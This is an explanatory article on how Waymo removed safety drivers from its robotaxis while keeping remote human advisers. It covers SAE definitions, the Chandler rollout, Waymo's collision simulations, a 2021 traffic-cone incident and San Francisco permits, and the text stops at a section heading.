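# Waymo's removal of safety drivers and its continued use of remote human advisers

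## Safety drivers, remote advice and remote driving

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent, in December 2016. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, said the fleet had over 3,000 vehicles in six US cities and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week.

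For years, a Waymo employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo first removed these safety drivers in and around Chandler, Arizona, where it opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, and it has since done the same in one US city after another. Remote staff still answer requests from cars when the software encounters an ambiguous situation. Waymo first called this team fleet response and now calls it Remote Assistance. Waymo says these people advise the cars and never drive them. Whether that is accurate depends on what counts as driving, which engineers define fairly precisely.

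### What a safety driver does

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat while the software drives, watches both the road and the software, and takes the wheel or brakes when something goes wrong. Waymo also uses the terms "autonomous specialist" and "vehicle operator". In 2019, the engineering body SAE International set up an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), with Ford, General Motors and Toyota. The group's first best practice was about choosing and training safety drivers. AVSC described them as on board and "responsible for safety oversight" during testing.

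The safety driver's job is to step in without waiting for a request. If the car edges toward a cyclist and the software detects no problem, a driver who sees it will brake anyway. The driver also has a foot near the pedal, which saves time. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 44 feet every second, so a correction that comes a second late is often useless.

Without a safety driver, nobody in the car can correct a driving error as it happens. A passenger may be able to ask for a stop, and a remote adviser may be able to answer a question, but the software has to catch its own mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that a car with an empty driver's seat needs far stricter safeguards on its remote help than a car with a human backup behind the wheel. That seems right, but no remote safeguard can replace a driver's ability to correct an error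 immediately.

Removing safety drivers still makes commercial sense because each one can look after only one car, while a remote worker might look after several, as Philip Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A taxi business paying for both a driver and the computer meant to replace the driver would struggle to make money.

### The driving task, Level 4 and the minimal risk condition

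Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The international standards body ISO publishes a technically equivalent text under the same title (2021). J3016 defines terms but imposes no requirements.

Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which is everything a person or system must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring and responding to the surroundings, planning maneuvers such as lane changes, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn or signals. It doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time.

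SAE International groups monitoring and responding together as object and event detection and response. If a ball rolls into the street, the driver, human or not, has to notice it, recognize it, get ready for a child to follow, and brake. This work is easy to overlook because it may involve no pedal or steering wheel for minutes at a time, but a person doing it is driving. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, made this point about General Motors' Super Cruise in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Wendling insisted that the human is still driving when Super Cruise steers and manages speed, because the human must keep watching for hazards such as a car cutting in or an object falling off a truck.

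J3016 defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, according to which parts of the driving the human and the system each do. Super Cruise is Level 2. At Level 3, an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task, normally does everything, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it also performs the fallback, which is whatever has to happen after a serious fault or when the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for. Those conditions might be limited to certain streets, weather or hours. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

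A Level 4 fallback ends in the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the car stops on the shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. But a stop in the car's own lane can also qualify, depending on the fault and the road, so a car in its minimal risk condition can still block traffic.

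The manufacturer assigns the SAE level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level. A car designed for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 whether or not a safety driver is in it. The level doesn't show whether the system is good enough to operate without a safety driver, so Waymo has to decide that on other evidence.

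### Where advice ends and driving begins

When a driverless car gets stuck, a person can remotely give it information or advice, or drive it. The 2021 edition of J3016 defines both kinds of help.

Remote assistance (section 3.23) is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice, by a person somewhere else, to a car in driverless operation. It is meant to let the trip continue when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated system keeps performing the complete driving task while it receives help. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object in its lane. The remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

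Remote driving (section 3.24) means performing part or all of the driving task or the fallback from a distance in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. The remote driver does or completes the work of detecting and responding to hazards, and has the authority to overrule the automated system. Many people call this teleoperation, but SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.

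Wendling called the distinction one of the thorniest issues the committee tackled. She gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. She said the car is Level 3 if a person in the operations center steers it around with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the car makes the pass on its own. The written standard is less strict. One of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, after which a remote driver takes it back to its yard. A car that needs a human for the fallback cannot be Level 4, but a human may drive a Level 4 car once it has stopped itself.

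The definitions are also weak on path planning. Planning a maneuver is part of the driving task, yet in another of SAE International's examples, a remote assistant gives the car a new path around a construction zone and this still counts as assistance. The justification is that the car follows the path itself and responds in real time to whatever it meets. This is convincing for steering and braking but less so for the choice of path. In 2026, Senator Markey asked Waymo and six other companies whether their remote staff could change a car's path.

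AVSC made the same distinction in November 2023, in a best practice for companies that develop or run such cars. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations from a remote location, "without direct control of the vehicle". In the process it sets out, the car collects sensor data, a trigger prompts a request, and the remote assistant responds. Dispatching cars, monitoring them remotely and talking to customers are separate functions, even if one person handles several of them. AVSC (2026) later added guidance on training remote assistants.

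AVSC also considers remote driving safety-critical and remote assistance not, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. The remote assistant's role is to save the company the cost and delay of sending someone to a stuck car, and nobody expects the assistant to notice a danger and step in. Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, led the push for these definitions. Its head of government relations, Interiano (2026), wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the automated system "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion".

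This account describes who is supposed to do what, and bad advice could still cause harm if the software fails to recognize it as bad. The industry is also describing its own practice, since Waymo had joined AVSC in January 2023, ten months before the document came out. The British standards body drew a similar boundary, however. BSI (2023) excludes the driving task, the fallback and "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. Under its definitions, someone who monitors a car from afar so that they can make such an intervention is doing remote driving, even if they never need to intervene.

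### One lane of cones, three ways

Suppose a robotaxi is on a two-lane, one-way street where workers have set a line of cones at an angle across the road. From the car's position, it is unclear whether the workers mean to close the left lane or the right.

If there is a safety driver, that person was already watching before the cones came into view. The driver spots a digger in the left lane, understands what the workers want, checks the mirror, takes the wheel and steers right. Once past the cones, the driver hands the car back to the software. This takes about as long as it would in an ordinary car.

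With remote driving, the car stops and connects to an operations center. If construction blocks the road, a remote driver there studies the camera feeds, works out what the cones mean, and steers the car around them. If a worker steps out from behind a digger, the driver has to see it on a screen and brake, so delay on the connection matters a great deal. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 feet in that time. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. It wrote to Markey that its remote staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10.

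With a remote adviser, the software has detected the cones but cannot tell which lane they close. It sends that question to a person, who looks at the pictures and answers that it is the left. The car then plans its own way into the right lane, waits for a gap, and steers. If the worker steps out, the car brakes without the adviser's involvement. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses nearly the same example and describes the car as continuing to act on its own sensor data while it waits for the answer and after the answer arrives. McNamara said the wait is usually a matter of seconds. That is much too long for avoiding a collision, but for a question about cones it delays the passenger a little and perhaps annoys the drivers behind.

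The table shows who does what. Here, "control" means only operating the steering, brakes and accelerator. SAE International strongly discourages loose use of the word because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it.

| Who helps | Who perceives | Who decides | Who controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The driver, from the seat | The driver | The driver |
| Remote driver | The remote driver, through cameras and a network link | The remote driver | The remote driver, over the same link |
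| Remote adviser | The automated system, with the adviser viewing the same scene | The adviser, on which lane the cones close; the system, on whether, when and how to move | The automated system |

The adviser makes decisions and can get them wrong. If the adviser names the wrong lane, the car's sensors would probably detect a digger standing in it, but they might miss a patch of wet concrete.

If the software misreads the cones and registers no problem, a safety driver would see the car heading into the closed lane and brake. A remote adviser would see nothing, because the car would not have sent a request. Koopman, who teaches engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and welcomed the 2023 best practice, told AutoVision News that remote assistance could become a safety problem if the car fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". He thinks frequent calls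 might be an economic concern for a fleet, but not a safety concern. A low number of requests can therefore mean either that the software copes well or that it fails to detect its own mistakes.

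## Taking the safety driver out in Chandler, 2017 to 2020

A safety driver can catch a mistake that the software misses, but only while paying attention, and Waymo found out early that drivers' attention often lapses. In 2012, when it was still a Google project, it tested a system that drove in a single freeway lane and relied on a human to take over immediately when needed. According to Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), the drivers trusted the system too much and didn't watch the road closely enough to take control safely. Waymo calls this the "handoff problem" and gives it as one reason for building a car that never needs a person to take over.

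Trained safety drivers presumably do better than that, but they don't prevent every crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a pedestrian on a dark street in a Phoenix suburb, according to a Canadian Underwriter article from later that year.

Waymo removed its own safety drivers in the same group of suburbs between 2017 and 2020, much more slowly than its announcements suggested.

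### Why Chandler

Chandler, southeast of Phoenix, has little rain, almost no snow, and wide, straight streets on a grid, all of which helped Waymo run driverless trips. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the driverless cars ran day and night, but only on roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or dust storms. A taxi service in the Arizona desert loses few working days to that weather rule.

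Mapping also favored a compact area, because a map of a few suburbs is easier to make and keep current than one of a whole metropolis. Before its cars drive anywhere, Waymo builds a three-dimensional map of the curbs, lane markings, crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs. The car compares this map with its sensor readings to work out exactly where it is, without relying on GPS. Waymo also knew the streets. In *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, Korosec (2017) wrote that the company had tested its Chrysler Pacifica minivans in Chandler since 2016, and that the mayor, Jay Tibshraeny, was an ardent supporter.

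State law also favored Arizona. Arizona already allowed cars with no driver, while California had until then confined them to private test tracks, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article that Consumer Watchdog reprinted in October 2018. When California opened its roads, it required companies to have $5 million in insurance or a bond and to declare that they had tested the cars in the planned area. Waymo's California permit covered rides only for employees and non-paying members of the public, and charging a fare required a separate permit, according to Said's *Waymo Gets Green Light For Robot Cars In California; No Humans Needed*. Waymo could therefore test near its headquarters in Mountain View, but not start a business there as it could in Arizona. In October 2020 its chief executive, John Krafcik, was still telling reporters he would "love the opportunity" to bring the service to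 California, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020).

### The first empty driver's seats

Krafcik announced the change at the Web Summit in Lisbon on November 7, 2017. The cars had been running this way since mid-October, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*.

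A Waymo car had already driven on a public road with nobody at the wheel in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small Google-built car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. But Krafcik said the Arizona cars were not "a one-time ride or a demo". In the written announcement, Waymo (2017) said that "a subset of our fleet" would now operate in part of the Phoenix region "with Waymo as the sole driver".

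Waymo's cars drove without a safety driver in a 100-square-mile area around Chandler, according to The Verge's report, *Waymo is first to put fully self-driving cars on US roads*. An employee usually still rode along, but in the back, where they could not grab the wheel if a sudden hazard appeared.

It is unclear how many cars ran this way. Korosec, writing in Fortune, reported about 100 minivans. *Look, Ma, No Anything Whatsoever* (Bigelow, 2017) mentioned only "some" test vehicles. The mileage Waymo published later suggests that there were few cars or that they seldom went out. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) put the company's driverless total at 74,000 miles through September 2020. Schwall and colleagues attribute 65,000 of those miles to the Phoenix area from January 2019 onward, which leaves about 9,000 for everything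 earlier. If 100 minivans had shared those miles, each would have covered about 90 in more than a year. Waymo may have left out trips with an employee in the back seat, which would partly explain the low mileage. Even so, Fortune's figure probably describes how many cars were equipped to run without a driver rather than how many regularly did.

The announcement said that members of the public would get rides in these cars "over the next few months", but most of them waited longer. In April 2018 Waymo applied to test driverless cars in California, listing 52 minivans. In the application, *Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Tester Program* (2018), Waymo stated that it had introduced driverless cars in metro Phoenix but also kept a separate fleet with test drivers. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020) mentions reports from that August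 of the cars having trouble with turns and with merging into heavy traffic. By October 2018 about 400 households in the Phoenix area could call a Waymo through its early rider program, a free trial that had begun in April 2017. Said reported that most of their rides still had a backup driver.

### Waymo One, with a driver

On December 5, 2018, Waymo launched a commercial service, Waymo One. It served "a couple hundred riders", all from the early rider program, across roughly 100 square miles that included Chandler, Tempe, Mesa and Gilbert, according to an Associated Press report summarized in *Waymo launches nation’s first commercial self-driving taxi service in Arizona* (2018). According to The Drive's *Waymo Finally Launches Its Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service* (2018), the cars ran around the clock and could carry three adults and a child.

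A year after Waymo announced that it no longer needed a person at the wheel, its first paying customers still rode with someone in the driver's seat. "At first, Waymo-trained drivers will supervise our Waymo One vehicles," Waymo (2018) wrote.

In the same post Waymo said it had already given driverless rides to some early riders. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) dates these rides to the summer of 2019 and says they went to a select group of a few hundred customers. Waymo probably gave occasional trial rides in 2018 and began regular ones the following summer. The early riders had signed non-disclosure agreements, so for a long time they were not free to describe what a driverless Waymo was like.

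In October 2019 these riders received an email saying that driverless cars were on the way. The email gave no starting date and told customers only that they might get a driverless car "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymo is close to offering autonomous rides with no backup driver* (2019). PYMNTS reported that the early rider program then had over 400 members and Waymo One about 1,000. A few reporters also got rides. Hawkins (2019) was heading north on Dobson Road in Chandler, in a minivan with nobody in front, when it seemed to take a wrong turn.

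By early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and 5 to 10 percent of them, or between 50 and 200, were driverless. Waymo suspended the service that spring, after the pandemic began.

### October 8, 2020

Waymo reopened without safety drivers. Waymo (2020) announced that from October 8, members of Waymo One could take driverless rides, bring friends and family, and talk about the experience. New customers would be able to join through the app over the following weeks. According to the Associated Press' *Waymo removing backup drivers from its autonomous vehicles* (2020), the service area was 50 square miles, about half of what Waymo One had covered at its launch.

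"In the near term," Waymo wrote, "100% of our rides will be fully driverless." The increase from at most 10 percent makes the change look larger than it was, because Waymo had also stopped offering rides with safety drivers, since drivers and passengers could infect each other during the pandemic. Waymo was fitting barriers between the front and back rows, and then planned to bring safety drivers back to add capacity and serve a larger area. It had evidently not yet cleared its driverless cars to go everywhere its supervised cars could.

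The October 2020 opening was still significant because the general public could now ride without a Waymo employee in the car and without signing a nondisclosure agreement.

Waymo hasn't published its fleet size for each of these steps. Webb and colleagues say the company had bought hundreds of Pacificas by 2020, but that figure covers all its work, with and without safety drivers.

### How Waymo decided

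Later that month, Waymo released two safety papers. One explains how the company decides that a car is ready to operate without a driver, and the other gives its crash data for the Phoenix area.

In the first, Webb and colleagues describe the decision to remove the safety driver as a judgment by executives, informed by a great deal of testing, with no single score that a car has to reach. In a new area, Waymo first drives manually, then lets the software drive with a safety driver aboard, and finally removes the driver. Each decision applies to one area, one use and one type of vehicle. A car ready for residential streets with a 25-mile-per-hour limit may not be ready for faster, mixed traffic a few blocks away.

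If the power steering or brakes fail in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel or press the pedal with extra force. A driverless car has no one to do this, so Waymo specifies backup steering and brakes and adds a second computer that can bring the car to a stop. After a total failure, simpler computers brake the car where it is, but after a milder fault it drives itself somewhere suitable, such as a side street, and waits for roadside assistance.

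Waymo judges the software on whether it avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys the traffic rules. Engineers test it in thousands of simulated emergencies that call for immediate braking or steering, and compare it with a model of a human driver based on recordings of real driving. They also run "simulated deployments", which are meant to show how the software would have done if Waymo had released it in a given area without a driver. One method reruns the software against old driving logs, which covers enormous distances quickly. The other uses drives on real streets with a safety driver, and simulates only the moments after the driver takes over. The second method is slower but more believable, because the software really was driving the car for nearly all of the distance.

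The hardest cases go to the Waymo Safety Board, a group of leaders from the safety, engineering and product teams. The standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive engineering. Before each launch, Waymo sets limits on how often various kinds of events may happen, giving the most weight to severe ones. It delays the launch if the evidence falls short, and otherwise starts on a small scale. On-call engineers can restrict some or all of the fleet at any hour.

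This is a sensible process, but outsiders can't check whether the Chandler cars passed easily or barely. Webb and colleagues call the limits conservative without giving them, and they describe the test scenarios and measures as proprietary. Waymo set the limits, gathered the evidence and made the decision. The paper describes Waymo's methods as of 2020, and it doesn't establish that Waymo applied all of them when it first ran cars with nobody in the driver's seat three years earlier.

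The pace at which Waymo removed safety drivers is perhaps better evidence of caution. It drove 65,000 miles without a safety driver in 21 months and 6.1 million with one in 2019 alone, whereas a reckless company would have removed more of its safety drivers sooner.

### Forty-seven contacts, most of them simulated

In the second paper, Schwall and colleagues tried to count every time a Waymo car touched anything, or would have, within the area and conditions approved for driverless trips. They included bumps that nobody would report to the police, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. The miles with safety drivers are from 2019, and the driverless miles are from January 2019 through September 2020.

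Safety drivers make the record look better than the software deserves. If the driver brakes and the car misses a truck, no collision appears in the data. Schwall and colleagues therefore tried to estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. For each takeover, they did the following:

1. They gave a simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded. The simulator then ran the same version of the software that had been in the car, to see what it would have done over the next few seconds.
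2. They checked whether the simulated car ever occupied the same space as another road user, assuming that everybody else moved as they really had.
3. Where there was an overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would react. If the simulated car slows for a pedestrian, for instance, the driver behind would presumably slow too, even though in reality that driver never had to.
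4. If the two still touched, they estimated how badly people might be hurt from the speed and angle of the impact.

More than 99.9 percent of takeovers produced no contact. Since 27 did turn into new collisions, there must have been over 27,000 takeovers in all, or at least one about every 230 miles. Schwall and colleagues count any switch out of automated mode as a takeover, and say that only a tiny fraction had to do with safety.

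The final count was 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts had also been real collisions. Schwall and colleagues used the simulated versions because the simulation showed that the collisions would have been somewhat worse without the safety driver.

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when one car turns across another's path | 1 | 14 |
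| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The two columns show fairly clearly which collisions the safety drivers helped with. They could do almost nothing about being hit from behind, and nearly all the rear-end collisions were real rather than simulated. But they prevented or softened 14 of the 15 angled collisions. With safety drivers aboard, the cars made contact with something 19 times in 6.1 million miles. By Waymo's own simulation, the number would have been 46 without them, so removing the drivers in 2019 would have more than doubled the contacts.

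Schwall and colleagues expected no injury in 30 of the 47 collisions. The other 17 fell into the lowest injury class, and eight of those were hard enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. Five of those eight were simulated. The worst was a collision with a car turning left across the minivan's path. In another, late at night, a driver came the wrong way down the minivan's lane. The simulated minivan braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

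Other people had broken a traffic rule or made some other error in nearly all the cases, including the eight worst. Waymo can fairly point this out, but good drivers spend much of their time coping with other people's errors, and the safety drivers had coped with most of these. Schwall and colleagues reply that safety drivers are better at this than the public. Waymo picks them for their good records and trains them, and since they don't have to steer or plan a route, they can give their full attention to the next hazard. That is reasonable, so the simulation shows that in 2019 the software was worse alone than with one of Waymo's safety drivers watching it, but not that it was worse than an average driver.

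The simulations could be wrong in either direction. Schwall and colleagues gave each simulated person one fixed response, whereas a real driver might have swerved in time or been looking at a phone. The simulations also left out second impacts, such as those that happen when a car spins into another lane. The models of human behavior belong to Waymo, so other researchers couldn't rerun them.

The only collision in the driverless miles happened in September 2020, when a car rear-ended a driverless minivan that was gradually slowing. The car's airbag went off. A safety driver would probably have made no difference.

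One collision in 65,000 miles is weak evidence of how often the driverless cars collide. At the simulated rate of about one contact every 130,000 miles, Waymo should have expected an average of half a contact over that distance, so none or one would have been unremarkable. The evidence on serious injuries is even weaker. By a standard rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in a given number of miles, its true rate could still be as high as three times in that distance. Zero serious injuries in 65,000 driverless miles is therefore compatible with one every 22,000 miles, or one in less than two years of driving for a typical American motorist. Nobody thinks the cars were that dangerous, but the driverless miles alone can't rule it out.

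Schwall and colleagues say that the 6.1 million supervised miles are enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, but not to draw meaningful conclusions about severe ones. Webb and colleagues cite an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that demonstrating safety from road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions. Waymo had to decide about Chandler long before it could have such evidence, and it relied on simulation and test tracks for the rest of its evidence. In February 2026 its cars were driving over four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so they covered 65,000 miles in under three hours.

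The data also leave out fleet response. Schwall and colleagues counted contacts, but not how often a car stopped and requested help, how long it waited, or how many trips failed. A minivan that blocked a lane for ten minutes while waiting for a reply would not appear among the 47 contacts.

### What Waymo said about its remote staff

Waymo never hid that it used remote staff, though it didn't always mention them. Before there was any driverless service, it told Phoenix New Times that people at a remote control center would still have to help keep things running smoothly. For example, a car that came upon a stalled vehicle in the road would call the center, where staff could see the problem on video. In its November 2017 announcement, Waymo discussed backup brakes and the more than 10 million miles a day that its software drove in simulation, but did not mention remote staff.

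California required more detail from Waymo. To test without a driver there, a company had to confirm that each car had a communication link to a "remote operator", explain how it would monitor the link and the cars, and train the operators. Waymo's April 2018 application includes a training program for "fleet response specialists", with classroom sessions, emergency procedures, supervised practice and a final assessment.

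When the permit came through that October, Waymo explained what its cars do in situations they can't handle. The car comes to a safe stop and follows set procedures, which include "contacting Waymo fleet and rider support for help in resolving the issue", as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Waymo Gets California’s OK For Human-Free Driving Tests As Robo-Car Skepticism Rises*. This help could mean either steering the car remotely or answering a question. At least one critic seems to have pictured remote steering. The Chronicle's article quoted him comparing driverless cars to "playing a video game, except lives will be at stake".

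In October 2020, Waymo said explicitly in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) that the public was riding with "no human driver controlling the car – either in the vehicle or remotely". The same post described the 65,000 miles as having "no remote operators", the term used on the California form. This doesn't necessarily contradict the form, which required remote operators to communicate with the car and its passengers but did not say they must be able to drive it. But a reader who knew only the post could easily have concluded that nobody was in remote contact with the cars.

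Webb and colleagues were more careful, writing that the remote assistant "cannot remotely control the vehicle." This describes what the staff are able to do, which is stronger than a promise about what they will do. They added that the software "does not require remote assistance for anything that is safety-critical or latency-sensitive", the latter meaning that a delay would matter. They described fleet response as confirming what the car has already detected and adding context.

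The staff have a somewhat larger role in other passages of the same paper. The software "is responsible for making every driving decision on the road", yet a remote assistant may "direct" the car to pull over and stop, for example because a road is closed far ahead. According to a footnote, fleet response provides "information and direction". A direction to stop is more than advice in the ordinary sense, even if the car does the braking and chooses where to stop. A wrong answer can also cause trouble, as it did in a 2021 incident with traffic cones in Chandler.

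## New cities and the first known errors by remote staff, 2021 to early 2024

In May 2021, seven months after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, a passenger filmed one of its minivans stalling at a row of traffic cones and then driving away from the crew that came to help. This is the earliest known case in which fleet response gave a car wrong guidance. Waymo had about 600 vehicles at the time, half of them in Chandler and nearby suburbs, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. Over the next three years, Waymo expanded the driverless service, with the support of remote staff, to cities where driving was much harder.

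### Cones in Chandler, May 2021

The passenger was Joel Johnson, a Waymo enthusiast who posted videos of his rides on YouTube as JJRicks. This ride was number 54 in the series, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 347* dates it to May 6.

The minivan was driving Johnson back from a supermarket when it stopped at a right turn because cones closed the lane it was about to enter. It sent fleet response a request for information, and Johnson called Waymo's support line. The employee who answered could see that the car had paused. She requested roadside assistance and asked Johnson to keep his seatbelt on in case the car started moving again.

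According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Goes Rogue, Blocking Traffic & Evading Capture* (2021), the car made the turn before any crew arrived and then stopped, obstructing the road. Because it had moved, it no longer counted as stranded. The employee found that no crew was assigned to it and had to request one again. The car then backed up and blocked the entire lane instead of half of it, while other drivers honked and a construction worker asked Johnson whether anybody could move it.

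Workers took the cones away, but the car sat still for a few more minutes with a clear path ahead, according to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*. When the roadside crew reached it, it drove off. It stopped at more cones farther on and drove off again as the crew approached. When it stopped again, a Waymo worker got in and drove Johnson to his destination. The video lasts 41 minutes.

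In a statement given to Johnson to show in the video, Waymo said that the car had "detected an unusual situation" and requested help, and that the "Fleet Response team provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the car to get back to its route. Waymo added that the car had driven safely throughout and that the company had since improved its process. In The Verge's report, which TechYes reposted, Waymo repeated that its remote staff can't "joystick" the cars.

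Waymo didn't say what the wrong guidance was. The specialist may have misjudged which lane was open, since the car made its turn soon after requesting guidance. If so, the error involved the same kind of question about cones that Waymo (2024) later used to explain fleet response.

Brad Templeton, a consultant who once worked with Google's car team, wrote in 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* that cars will sometimes misread cones and remote operators will sometimes give bad instructions, but that Waymo's real mistake was failing to recover gracefully. Outside experts quoted in ABC17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* also blamed the technology and saw a series of mistakes in the video.

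Templeton seems right about this. The bad answer probably affected only one turn, and most of the remaining delay came from Waymo's failure to keep the car still while a crew walked up to it. Waymo had said in its safety paper the previous year that a remote assistant could direct a car to pull over and stop. Either nobody gave that direction or the car didn't stay stopped. The support employee, the remote specialist and the roadside crew also seem to have had different information. A safety driver would have taken the wheel at the first cone.

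The employee also told Johnson on the call that Waymo's crews waited in a central spot, usually two to five miles away, and had never been assigned one to a car. He had assumed that a crew followed every driverless car. She asked whether he had been stranded before, and he said twice. If the numbering of his videos roughly matches his number of rides, that is about one failure in 18 rides, but he may well have taken other rides without filming them.

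Nobody was hurt, and the car never needed an answer within a second or two. The episode therefore fits Waymo's claim that its cars don't depend on remote help for anything safety-critical, but it also shows that "advice" can leave a car in a worse place than where it started.

### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo has followed roughly the same steps in each new place. It maps the streets and tests with safety drivers, as it did in Chandler, then removes the drivers and carries its own employees. It then carries invited members of the public, often for free, and eventually lets anyone with the app order a car.

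The largest change in risk comes when the safety drivers leave, before any customer has ridden in a driverless car in that city. The first riders are employees, who can tolerate a failed trip and describe it in detail afterward. Pedestrians and other drivers, however, share the road with the driverless cars from the first day.

The later stages test the service as much as the driving. Riders from the public ask to go to awkward addresses and leave doors open. With more cars on the road, more of them may need fleet response at the same time. The city's police and firefighters also have to know what to do with a car that has no driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* lists working with them among the company's safety practices, along with a program to manage fatigue among safety drivers.

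Waymo's record in Chandler was of limited help in San Francisco. Waymo approves an area, a use and a type of vehicle together, and San Francisco changed two of the three. The electric Jaguar I-PACE replaced the Chrysler minivan, and the city had hills, fog, streetcars and double-parked vans instead of wide suburban streets.

### San Francisco, permit by permit

In Arizona, the dates of each stage come mostly from Waymo's own announcements. The stages in California are better documented because a company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether it may run automated cars on public roads, with or without a safety driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger transport, decides whether it may carry the public and charge for rides. The commission has separate pilot and deployment programs for cars with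 and without drivers, and companies can charge for rides only in the deployment programs.

| Date | What changed in San Francisco | Safety driver aboard? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Waymo invites members of the public to ride free | Yes | CPUC pilot permit for cars with drivers |
| September 2021 | Waymo may offer a commercial service, subject to the CPUC | Yes | DMV deployment permit |
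| February 2022 | Waymo may charge passengers | Yes | CPUC deployment permit for cars with drivers |
| March 2022 | Employees begin driverless rides | No | DMV driverless testing permit |
| November 2022 | Waymo may give the public free driverless rides | No | CPUC driverless pilot permit |
| August 10, 2023 | Waymo may charge for driverless rides at any hour | No | CPUC driverless deployment permit |

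Waymo thus went through the later stages twice, first with a safety driver and then without one. Each time, it carried employees before invited riders. The second round took about 17 months from the first employee rides to the final vote.

Waymo was slower than its main competitor, General Motors' Cruise, which began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at first only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to Fortune (2023), Waymo asked the commission to let it run any number of cars on over 95 percent of San Francisco's road mileage.

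In January 2023, city officials wrote to the commission that driverless cars "have interfered with traffic and transit operations", and asked for "further restraint and demonstrated improved performance" before the service grew. Over the following months, the city's transportation and fire departments reported dozens of cases of robotaxis stopping and blocking the road, according to Fortune (2025). The officials feared that one would eventually stop in front of a fire engine on its way to a call.

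These complaints were mainly about cars stopping rather than collisions. A Level 4 car may stop in its lane when it can't continue. The stop can last ten seconds or half an hour, depending on how quickly the software recovers, a remote adviser answers or a crew arrives. So San Francisco was complaining partly about the remote and roadside support for the cars, which the permits describe in much less detail than the cars themselves.

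The commission approved both companies' applications by three votes to one, after what *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) calls a contentious public hearing. A week later a Cruise car with a green light failed to yield to a fire truck crossing its path, and the two collided. The DMV responded by limiting how many cars Cruise could run. Waymo kept its permission and grew slowly. In February 2024 it said it had a permit for 250 cars in San Francisco and ran about 100 at a time, according to Electrek (2024). New riders had to join a waiting list until June 2024.

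### Central Phoenix and Los Angeles

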